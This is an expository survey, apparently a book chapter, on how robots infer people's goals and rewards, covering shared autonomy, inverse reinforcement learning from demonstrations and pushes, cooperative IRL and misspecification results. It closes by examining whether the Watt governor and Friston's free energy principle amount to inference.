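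In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (January 2026), Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues trained a neural network to choose γ from the whole belief and the surroundings. The belief comes from a noisily rational model in which a command is less probable the further its direction and size are from the best ones for a given goal. They calibrated the model on 1,968 cursor movements with known goals, then tested it on 194 others. It identified the goal correctly 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. Guesses are most useful early on, but about a quarter of them are still wrong at that stage, which is a good reason for the machine to start with a small share.

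Twelve people then used the system to steer a cursor around obstacles. They reached the target in 98.3% of trials, compared with 72.1% without help and 86.8% when they set the machine's share of control themselves. They took an average of 3.3 seconds, compared with 8.4 without help. The machine's share averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and later rose to 0.74. The system also did well at robot-arm tasks, but those were simulated, so the results with people show only that it works for a cursor.

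*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, October 2026) tested a real robot arm with 20 people, who used a game controller to pick items out of a container while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The robot combines gaze and joystick movements into a belief over six known goals. It sets its share of control by the entropy of this belief, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Let H be the entropy divided by its largest possible value, so that H is 1 when all the goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The robot gives a weight of H to following the person's command and 1 − H to approaching the likely goals.

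The corridor example shows how much the robot's weight depends on β, although Genua and colleagues use a different model of how goals produce commands. At β = 1, the weight would be 0.47 after one step to the left and 0.87 after two. At β = 0.1, it would be 0.01 and then 0.03, so the person would still have nearly all the control.

On a real robot, the system reduced the time to retrieve an object by at least 61%, the length of the arm's path by 44% and the amount of steering by 60%, compared with two other methods of shared control. But if two of the six objects are equally likely and the other four are ruled out, H is only 0.39, so the robot has most of the control even though it has no basis for choosing between the two. Its part of the formula then pulls the arm towards the midpoint between them, where there may be nothing to pick up. This does little harm early in a reach, but the person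 has to steer towards one of the objects before the arm gets to the midpoint.

An object missing from the list would cause more trouble here than in the corridor. A robot avoiding a pedestrian can keep away when its predictions are uncertain, but a helper that assigns high probability to the wrong object will pull against the person it is meant to help.

### Prompting a person to reveal her goal

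So far the robot has only watched, but it could instead set up the situation so that the person's next action is informative, much as the rat went to look at the clue before choosing an arm. In the corridor, a step left has a probability of 0.88 if she wants the left object and 0.12 if she wants the right one, so the robot learns a lot from seeing it. If both objects were on her left, a step left would be equally probable whichever one she wanted, and the robot would learn nothing from it about her goal.

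Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call a situation a critical decision point if different goals lead to clearly different next actions. They measure how much the actions differ by adding up the differences in action probabilities between every pair of goals. The robot looks a few moves ahead and picks an action that helps with the task and makes a critical decision point more likely.

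In one of their tests, a person and a robot took turns preparing one of 30 dishes in a kitchen, and only the person knew which. Many recipes start the same way, so the ingredients on the counter might do for either a salad or a stew. If the robot put the kale in a bowl, it would be guessing that the dish was the salad. Instead it fetches the last of the shared ingredients, which leaves the person with only steps that belong to one dish or the other. She now has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, and the robot learns which dish she is making.

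Ghose and colleagues also had a robot play hide-and-seek against a person whose position it often couldn't see. In both tasks, in simulation and with real robots, the method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. But it needs a complete list of goals and a person who chooses reliably and doesn't change her mind. At β = 0.1, she would step left with probability 0.55 if she wanted one object and 0.45 if she wanted the other, so even a perfectly arranged choice would reveal very little about her goal.

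### What a low β can mean

The woman who went left, right, left, right may have wanted one of the objects and been careless about getting there. She may have been pacing while on the phone or looking for something she had dropped, or she may have changed her mind three times. A model with fixed goals gives the same low β in all these cases, because β measures only how well the listed goals predict her steps.

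This hardly matters for a robot that only has to avoid her, because it should give her more room in every case. It matters a great deal for a robot that shares control, because someone whose hand shakes as she steers towards a cup needs more help, while someone steering towards an unlisted object needs the robot to stop interfering. A robot that reduces its share of control whenever it is uncertain will interfere less with the second person, but it will also give less help to the first, who may be the person it was built for.

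The pattern of her errors could help to separate the two cases. A shaking hand strays to both sides of the route, while a hand heading for an unlisted object keeps straying in the same direction. But the robot can use this difference only if its model includes both possibilities. Fisac and colleagues suggest treating a fall in β as a signal to revise the model, which seems the right use for it, though the modeller still has to supply the alternatives. (Errors can also be systematic, a difficulty for robots that try to learn everything a person values.)

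A high β doesn't prove that something has a goal either. If a ball rolled down a sloping corridor to the left object, the robot would infer a high β and a strong desire for that object. Its model doesn't include the possibility that the ball has no goal, because the modeller assumed that whatever moves along the corridor is trying to get somewhere.

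## A robot learning what a person wants from demonstrations and corrections

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table, and a woman sitting nearby thinks it is holding the cup too high. She pushes the arm down. Most robots built to work near people would yield to her push, then return to their planned path as soon as she let go. The robot already has the cup's destination, so it doesn't need to infer a goal. To do better next time, it has to learn how she wants the cup carried.

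### From behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns as much of it as possible. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem: given measurements of somebody's behaviour over time, find the reward that it maximises. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features:

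r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

For the cup, the features φ might be how close it is to the table, how upright it is and how short its path is. The modeller lists the features and the robot learns the weights θ.

If the person demonstrates a path and the robot assumes that it is optimal, the path's total reward must be at least as high as that of every alternative. Many sets of weights satisfy these inequalities, including all zeros, which give every path the same reward. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But people make mistakes, and after one bad demonstration there may be no useful weights that satisfy all the inequalities.

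In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir solved this problem by using the noisily rational model to update beliefs about rewards, much as the robot in the corridor updated its beliefs about goals. Ziebart and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole paths in 2008, giving each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Of all the probability distributions over paths that reproduce the demonstrator's average height, tilt and so on, this one has the most entropy, so it assumes the least beyond those averages. If she carries cups 20 cm above the table on average, the robot adjusts the weight on closeness until the paths it predicts also average 20 cm.

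### Learning from one push

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) extended work from 2017 and 2018 in which a robot learns from a person's pushes during a task. They assume that a person pushes because the robot is doing something wrong, so each push is evidence about the weights.

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses: either the woman doesn't care about the cup's height or she wants it low. It gives the second a probability of 0.1, the prior that Losey and colleagues used in one simulation. A push moves the cup 20 cm and costs her effort worth 1 unit of reward. If she wants the cup low, 20 cm less height is worth 2 units to her and 20 cm more costs her 2. With β = 1, the noisily rational model gives:

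| What she does | Probability if she doesn't care | Probability if she wants it low | Robot's new belief that she wants it low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the arm alone | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Pushes the cup down | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Pushes the cup up | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A second push down raises the probability to 0.56 and a third to 0.81, if each push has the same value to her. Doing nothing is also evidence, since someone who wanted the cup low would probably have pushed.

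With several weights that can each take any value, a full update is too slow for a moving arm. Losey and colleagues keep a single best estimate θ̂ instead. The robot first bends its planned path in the direction of the push, moving the neighbouring points along with the one she pushed, and assumes that she prefers the bent path to the planned one. It then looks for the weights θ that maximise

θ · [Φ(bent) − Φ(planned)] − (θ − θ̂)² / 2α

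Here Φ is the total of each feature along a path. The first term favours weights that make the bent path better, and the second keeps the estimate from jumping too far. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + α[Φ(bent) − Φ(planned)]

If the push raises the closeness feature by 0.3 and α is 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.15. The robot then replans the rest of its route. Because it has learned a weight and not just a new path, it will also carry the cup lower over a second table.

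Ten people tried this on a real seven-jointed arm. In separate tasks, they had to make it hold the cup upright, carry it lower and keep it away from a laptop. The learning arm needed less force and less of their time than an arm that gave way and then returned to its plan. They rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other arm, but found it no more predictable.

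The experimenters chose the objective and showed each person the desired path so that they could measure the robot's errors. The robot also had only one weight to learn in each task. The study therefore shows that people can convey a simple objective by pushing the robot, but not that a robot can discover what they value.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and switching off

A push is only one way of revealing a preference. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour as noisily rational choices. The modeller has to specify the options that the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour that each option stands for:

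| What the person does | Options she chose from | Robot behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a path | Every path she could have shown | That path |
| Pushes the arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Compares two paths | The two paths | That path |
| Switches the robot off | Off, or leave it running | Stopping where it is, or finishing its plan |

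The probability of a choice c is then proportional to exp(β r(ψ(c))), where ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for. When the options are all possible paths, this formula has the same form as the earlier maximum-entropy model, and as β grows without limit it becomes the inequalities of Ng and Russell.

If the robot had shown the woman two paths 20 cm apart and she had picked the lower one, its belief that she wants the cup low would have risen only from 0.10 to 0.16. A push raises it to 0.27, partly because someone who didn't care would seldom make the effort to push. The robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, as long as they are independent given the reward. It can also work out which kind to ask for. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later.

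Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may be wrong about which actions the person could have taken. Suppose the arm is on the far side of the table, where the woman can't reach it. If the robot wrongly assumes that she could have pushed it, then it treats her not pushing as evidence and halves the probability that she wants the cup low.

### A reward that only the person knows

In the methods described so far, the person acts and the robot infers what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with this. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning might try to get coffee for itself. The second is that an efficient demonstration is often a poor lesson. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might explain the steps or show it where the spare beans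 are, which she would not do if she were only making coffee for herself.

Their solution is a game in which two players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s and the actions of the human and the robot. Only the human knows the parameter θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns more from what the human does. Neither player has an explicit aim of teaching or learning, but both can get more reward if the robot learns θ.

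Their example is about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples:

| What she makes | What the robot then makes | Her items are worth | The robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
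| One of each | 50 of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |

The robot in this table assumes that she makes what she likes best. When it sees two staples, it concludes that θ could be anything below 0.5, so it makes only staples. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. This is her best strategy whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot.

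They also simulated a robot learning from a demonstration on a grid, with 500 different reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best place and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator visited other good places as well. The robot learned the reward better from the teacher by every measure. It did best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrator's behaviour. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

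Solving the game exactly is hard, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a POMDP in which the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In the paper's larger problems, the simulated person taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. A real person may not know what the robot expects of her, and a robot that interprets her ordinary behaviour as teaching could misread it.

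### Three explanations of the same push

Most of these methods assume that people tend to choose what is better for them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a robot could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The robot can observe only the resulting policy, p(R).

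Suppose that the robot has watched the woman for so long that it can predict every push she will ever make. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| How she chooses | What she wants | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| She always picks the best action | The cup low (reward R) | Carry it low |
| She always picks the worst action | The cup high (reward −R) | Carry it high |
| She follows a fixed rule: push high cups down | Nothing (reward zero) | Anything |

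All three predict the same pushes in every situation, so more observation cannot tell them apart. This makes the problem worse than the trade-off between priors and costs in reaching, which experimenters can reduce by varying the blur. The robot can't avoid the risk by choosing a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the robot follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

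When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the woman's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The fixed-rule explanation is that program with a reward of zero added. The perfectly rational explanation adds little more, because any policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward then makes her perfectly anti-rational. All three explanations are therefore about as simple as possible.

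A sensible explanation would treat some of her actions as mistakes and specify which ones and how large they are. For example, when researchers had people think about the last digits of their social security numbers, the digits affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning has to include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such an account is probably much longer than the three degenerate explanations, so favouring simpler explanations would rule it out.

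They argue for this last step but don't prove it, and program length depends on the programming language. But their case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on that step. If we take the sensible explanation, whatever its length, and reverse both the planner and the reward, we get another that fits just as well and is only a few symbols longer. In the reversed explanation, the woman wants the opposite of everything she really wants. Simplicity therefore gives the robot almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

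People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and conclude that a robot needs some of them too.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision might also help show what that person wants. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confident manner. She calls in either case, but the first calculation uses the cards and the second uses Bob's behaviour. To tell which calculation she made, an observer would have to know which of her internal variables stood for cards. Measuring the variables does not settle how to interpret them,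 as with free energy in a brain.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A robot that assumes noisy rationality avoids the three-way ambiguity, but real people are not noisily rational. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the model are harmless if the robot has unlimited data. They found that no error is harmless if the robot assumes people are perfectly rational. But if it assumes noisy rationality, it learns a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the person takes the best actions most often, even if her mistakes follow a quite different pattern from the one the model predicts.

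If the learned reward also has to rank all the worse policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong β, because it changes only the scale of the reward and not the order of her preferences.

Neither guarantee covers a wrong model of what actions do or a wrong discount factor, which is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected small errors of these kinds to do little harm, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. No matter how small the error in the discount factor is, the learned reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which they call a very large distance.

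A robot watching a person can't detect certain bonuses in the person's reward. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.95, and we give every state s a number Φ(s) and add 0.95 Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a long path the discounted additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the altered reward predicts the same behaviour. But if the true factor is 0.94, the additions leave 0.01 Φ(s) for each new state. Where Φ(s) is 1,000, that is 10 units, much larger than an ordinary reward of 1.

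Skalse and Abate also showed that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. Someone who very slightly prefers low cups behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers high ones, so a tiny error can make the robot infer the opposite preference. This mistake does little harm if the person is almost indifferent. It matters more if they care a lot but choose carelessly, and their behaviour can look the same in both cases.

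### Errors that all point the same way

Unlike random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many choices, systematic ones add up. Suppose the woman wrongly believes a cup is full. The robot knows it is empty and carries it tilted, and she keeps pushing it upright. If the probabilities are the same as for lowering the cup, five pushes raise the robot's belief that she wants even empty cups upright from 0.10 to 0.98. The robot's model treats pushes caused by her false belief as evidence of what she wants for empty cups.

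Risk aversion can mislead a robot in a similar way. Suppose a person always makes a robot's arm take 2 seconds longer to avoid a 1% chance of a spill. If the robot assumes that she maximises expected reward and otherwise cares only about time, it will infer that a spill is at least as bad as a 200-second delay. But she may simply dislike gambling, and accept a delay of only 60 seconds to prevent a spill that would otherwise be certain. The robot will then waste her time when preventing a certain spill takes between 60 and 200 seconds.

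Losey and colleagues simulated a person whose pushes had a systematic error. She wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards her body as well. A robot that updated every weight after each push wrongly learned that she wanted the cup close to her, and she then had to undo this. She corrected the robot in 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 when it updated only the weight whose feature had changed most.

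In an experiment with 12 people, updating one weight at a time, on the assumption that each push is meant to correct one thing, also led to fewer changes in the wrong direction. It gave a better final estimate when both the cup's height and its angle needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle from accidental changes but learned the height less accurately.

### How much does a robot need to assume?

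Modest assumptions may be enough for many tasks. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that assuming noisy rationality is sufficient if people choose the best action more often than any other and the robot has the right discount factor and model of the world. A designer can also restrict the rewards that the robot considers. A robot that learns only a few weights for height, tilt and distance cannot learn a reward with elaborate hidden bonuses. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the true reward must still be among those the robot considers. The same difficulty arises when a goal is missing from a robot's list.

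Some current robots avoid the problem by inferring less. *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a small airship that people direct with pushes and spoken commands. The blimp keeps a set of guesses about which of several known destinations the person has in mind and how its path there should curve. A push makes the guesses that predict motion in the same direction more likely. When an obstacle blocks the direct route, a person can get the blimp past it by pushing towards the wrong destination, then say "go right". The blimp identified the destination within five pushes or commands in 86% of 300 trials, and usually needed only two.

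The blimp can follow a curved path round an obstacle that only the person knows about, but it doesn't learn that she wants to avoid the obstacle, so she might have to steer it round again on a trip to somewhere else. A robot that learned a reward could use what it learned on both trips, but it might learn the wrong reward.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the cooperative game requires each person to have a true utility function that the robot can identify. They propose that an AI system should keep people able to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without forming beliefs about what they actually want. In the simplest case, someone who can choose with certainty among k different goals has a power of log₂ k, so doubling k adds one unit. A system with this objective doesn't have to infer R, but it still needs a model of how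 people would act given each possible goal. Such a model is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and their result implies that the system cannot learn it from behaviour alone.

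## A steam-engine governor described as performing inference

The Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed, is a harder case than the people whose goals the robots had to work out in the last two sections. Nobody doubted that those people wanted something, but hardly anyone thinks that the governor wants or believes anything, and Newton's laws explain everything it does. Researchers have nevertheless described it with the same free-energy equations they use for a reaching arm. Friston's free energy principle goes much further, holding that any persisting thing with a suitable boundary will look as if it infers the causes of what acts on it.

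### How the governor works

A steam engine drives a flywheel, which turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage starts to close the steam valve. When somebody connects another loom and the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

Let ψ be the angle between the arms and the spindle, and ω the speed of the flywheel. The standard equations are:

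ψ″ = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m)ψ′

Iω′ = k cos ψ − G

In the first equation, the spin throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them down and friction slows them. In the second, the steam turns the flywheel with a torque k cos ψ, which weakens as the arms rise, and the load G holds it back. (The other letters are constants: the gear ratio n, the length l of the arms, the mass m of a ball, the friction b, the flywheel's moment of inertia I, and g for gravity.) The engine runs steadily at the angle ψ0 where the torque balances the load. Close to that angle, the second equation simplifies to

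ω′ = −(k/I) sin ψ0 × (ψ − ψ0)

so the engine slows when the arms are too high and speeds up when they are too low.

### Control without representation

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to question the idea that the mind works like a digital computer. In his comparison, as set out in Hutson's *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021), a computer doing the governor's job would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change needed, adjust the valve and start again. The governor has no such separate steps, because its arms and the engine affect each other continuously. Van Gelder suggested that minds might work more like governors than like computers, though he did not think that a governor has a mind.

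An obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder denied this, partly because the arms take time to respond, so their angle doesn't always match the speed. The philosopher William Bechtel answered in 1998 that a wrong representation is still a representation. He also argued that the angle does more than correlate with the speed, because another part of the system uses it to set the valve. Hutson suspects that people resist this answer because the arms physically push the valve instead of passing it information. But an engineer could replace the linkage with a quite different mechanism that carried the same information.

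If Bechtel and Hutson are right, representation in this sense is very common. The float in a toilet cistern stands for the water level, and a valve uses the float to control the inflow. So the governor's arms may well represent the engine's speed, but this does little to make the governor an agent.

### One equation, two descriptions

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, gave the governor a generative model. In this model, the observed angle ψ is a hidden angle plus noise. As in the derivation of the PID controller, they assume that the hidden angle returns to ψ0 by itself, so fast that the estimate of it stays there. Leaving out constants, the free energy is then

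F = ½π(ψ − ψ0)²

where π is the precision of the observed angle. An action a that reduces F changes at the rate

a′ = −(∂ψ/∂a) × π(ψ − ψ0)

Here ∂ψ/∂a is how far the angle moves for each unit of action. Baltieri and colleagues set it to sin ψ0 and set π to k/I, which gives the engine equation again, with a in place of ω. Each part of the equation now has two descriptions:

| Symbol | In mechanics | In active inference |
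|---|---|---|
| ψ0 | Angle at which steam balances the load | Expected angle |
| ψ − ψ0 | Displacement of the arms | Prediction error |
| k/I | Strength of the steam relative to the flywheel's inertia | Precision of the observation |
| sin ψ0 | How sharply the torque changes with the angle | Assumed effect of action on the angle |
| ω | Speed of the engine | Action |

Suppose k/I is 4, ψ0 is 30 degrees and the arms are 0.1 radians too high. On either description, the engine slows by 4 × sin 30° × 0.1 = 0.2 radians per second every second.

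The match depends on the choice of constants. The engine's motion fixes only the product of π and ∂ψ/∂a, which is 2 here, so a precision of 2 and an effect of 1 would fit the motion equally well. Measurements of the engine therefore cannot show how much weight the supposed inference gives to observations. Oddly, a heavier flywheel would also lower k/I and with it the chosen precision, so on this description the arm angle would get less weight even though the arms had not changed.

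The expected angle, ψ0, is not independent of the behaviour it is meant to explain. When a heavier load makes the engine settle at a lower speed and a smaller angle, the modeller changes ψ0 to match. The beliefs attributed to Dennett's lectern were likewise chosen by someone who already knew where it would stay.

The description can hold even when the governor fails to steady the engine. In the full equations, the engine settles to a steady speed ω0 only if b/m is greater than 2k cos ψ0 / Iω0. With the numbers above and an ω0 of 10 radians per second, b/m must be more than about 0.69 per second. With less friction, the arms overshoot further on every swing. Near the balance point, the engine still satisfies the equation for an action that reduces free energy, yet F grows from swing to swing. This happens because the derivation assumes that the angle responds to action at once, whereas real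 arms have inertia.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the generative model belongs to the observer. Looking for it inside the governor, they argue, would be a category mistake, like supposing that an electron calculates its distance from other electrons before it moves. They add that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They still recommend active inference as a common language for control theory, psychology and physics. Their argument is convincing about the governor, but it can't show that brains have no internal models, because a description that fits a system without a model may also fit a system that has one.

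### The free energy principle in general

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, extends this kind of description to almost any system, in what he calls a "heuristic proof". It starts with states that change partly by rule and partly at random:

rate of change = f(state) + noise

Friston assumes that, in the long run, the system spends a settled share of its time in each state. These shares serve as probabilities. He then divides the states into four groups:

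- External states belong to the surroundings.
- Sensory states respond to external states and affect internal ones, but internal states do not affect them directly.
- Active states respond to internal states and affect external ones, but external states do not affect them directly.
- Internal states have no direct contact with external ones.

The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket, b. For an internal state x and an external state y, the blanket has to satisfy

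p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b)

If a cell's membrane is a Markov blanket, someone who knows the membrane's state learns nothing more about the inside of the cell by examining the fluid around it. According to Friston, a candle flame has no Markov blanket, because streaming gas destroys any pattern at its surface almost immediately.

The next step is to rewrite the rule f in terms of the long-run probabilities. On average, the internal and active states drift towards more probable combinations while also circling, which Friston compares to walking up a winding mountain path. Since improbable states are surprising, this drift tends to reduce surprise.

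To call this inference, Friston needs a map from internal states to beliefs about external ones. Later versions of the theory define this map by pairing the most likely internal state with the most likely external state for each state of the blanket. Suppose that when the membrane is at b, the most likely inside state is 0.5b and the most likely outside state is 2b. An inside state of 3 then goes with a membrane state of 6 and an outside state of 12, so 3 can stand for the belief that the outside is at about 12. If these beliefs match the true posterior, free energy equals surprise, and the drift is also a descent on free energy. The internal states look as if they infer what is outside, and the active states as if they keep the system in its usual condition.

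Earlier versions of the argument held that living things must minimise free energy because they would otherwise fall apart. Friston admits that this was somewhat tautological and reverses it, arguing that anything that exists will appear to minimise free energy. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* also applies the principle to anything that physically exists. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* finds Markov blankets at every scale, from planets and cities down to commuters and their cells. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, argue that every living system has a Markov blanket and that smaller blankets can assemble into larger ones. Even if they are right, having a blanket can't be what makes something alive or an agent, because so many other things have one.

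### A simulated primordial soup

Friston illustrated the argument with a simulation of 128 particles, which he called a primordial soup. Each particle had a position and three chemical states that varied chaotically. Particles affected each other only when close together. They repelled each other strongly at short range and attracted each other weakly if their chemical states were similar. An outside force pulled them all towards the centre. Friston also prevented a randomly chosen third of the particles from affecting the chemistry of the others.

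After 2,048 seconds of simulated time, Friston recorded which particles had interacted during the last 256 seconds and labelled the eight most interconnected ones as internal. The blanket consisted of the particles that affected these eight, the particles that these eight affected, and any others that affected that second group. The internal particles lay close together inside the blanket. In the blanket itself, active particles supported an outer surface of sensory ones, rather as a cell's skeleton supports its membrane.

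Friston then tested whether the chemistry of the internal particles could predict the movement of the external ones. For five of the 82 external particles, the relationship was stronger than any he found after reversing the external record in time. If the 82 tests were independent, the chance of at least five such results would be about 0.003. (Friston's figure of 0.00052 is the chance of at least six.) In further simulations, he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from affecting their neighbours' chemistry. Each time, the structure fell apart within 512 seconds.

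These results are good evidence that simple short-range forces can produce a cell-like structure whose parts depend on each other, but weaker evidence that the structure performs inference. Friston compares the link between inside and outside to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which fell into step because they hung from the same beam, and nobody supposes that one clock had beliefs about the other. His rule for identifying the blanket also does not show that the inside and outside are independent given the blanket, because it would draw a blanket around almost any eight particles.

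Friston recognised that there must be countless Markov blankets and asked what is special about the living ones. He conjectured that they have unusually low entropy, meaning they keep to a narrow range of states. But a stone has low entropy too, so he added to the conjecture that living things move among the states they occupy. He speculated that this might eventually lead to a measure of how lifelike something is.

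### Does the derivation work?

In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai published a technical critique of the principle. They found that different papers had defined the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways, and that rewriting the rule f required unstated assumptions. They also gave counterexamples to Friston's 2013 result linking a system's average motion to free energy. They didn't claim that the general idea was beyond repair.

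A small example shows one of the difficulties. Suppose that the temperature b of a membrane fluctuates around zero, and that the temperatures of the inside, x, and the outside, y, both drift towards it:

b′ = −b + noise

x′ = b − x + noise

y′ = b − y + noise

The three sources of noise are independent and equally strong. The inside and outside interact only through the membrane, but the membrane is not a perfect Markov blanket. Even when we know its present temperature, x and y have a correlation of 0.2, because both respond slowly and still depend partly on how warm the membrane was a little earlier.

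Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined linear systems of this kind with weak connections between the parts. They point out that a system can have an interface through which all influence passes without having a Markov blanket, and vice versa. The theory also requires that the circling part of the motion not link one group of states to another. They found that systems meet these requirements only in a very narrow range of cases, where influence is equally strong in both directions. If the inside and outside influenced the membrane as strongly as it influenced them, and there was enough damping to keep the system stable, the leftover correlation would be exactly zero. Living things are seldom so symmetrical; a leaf, for example, responds to the sun but has no noticeable effect on it.

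Their other main objection is that the argument rests on confusing the average rate of change of a state with the rate of change of its average. Suppose the membrane is at 1 degree. The inside is then at 0.5 degrees on average and is warming at an average rate of 0.5. But the average inside temperature for a given membrane temperature is always half the membrane temperature, and the membrane is cooling at an average rate of 1. That average is therefore falling at 0.5, although the inside is typically getting warmer.

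The difference arises because the inside depends on its history as well as on the present state of the membrane. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the free energy gradient is of little use for predicting what a particular system will do. They compare it with the claim that organisms, on average, maximise the number of genes they pass on, which does little to help predict an animal's next move.

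Some defenders reply that the principle was only ever about averages. This avoids the mathematical error but doesn't answer that last complaint. Others appeal to sparse coupling, the fact that each part of a large system usually interacts with only a few others. In 2022, Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa worked out the conditions under which such coupling produces a blanket in systems with Gaussian steady states, and agreed that it doesn't always do so. Dalton Sakthivadivel argued in the same year that very large, sparsely connected systems will almost always have something close to a blanket.

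*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) develops a more thorough reply, which considers whole paths through time instead of momentary states. In the example, if we knew the membrane's entire history, knowing the temperature inside would not help us infer the temperature outside, since only independent noise would be left. An interface therefore does produce a blanket when we consider paths. This answers the first objection well, but it makes the principle less useful for identifying agents, because three drifting temperatures now satisfy a condition that they failed before.

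### Boundaries in models and boundaries in the world

Even a flawless derivation would not settle what a Markov blanket is. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the term as a statistical convenience. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables that a statistician needs to know to ignore all the rest. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri call this a "Pearl blanket", and they use "Friston blanket" for one that is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They accuse researchers of conflating the two, and so of moving from the claim that a scientist makes inferences with a model to the claim that an organism makes inferences itself.

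The location of a Pearl blanket depends on which variables the scientist includes. Someone who models a steam engine using only the flywheel, the arms and the valve will find one blanket around the arms. Adding a stoker who watches the arms and shovels coal accordingly gives a different blanket. Both scientists may be right about their own models, and the mathematics does not determine which blanket is the governor's real edge. To use a blanket as a boundary in the world, a scientist needs a separate argument for choosing those variables.

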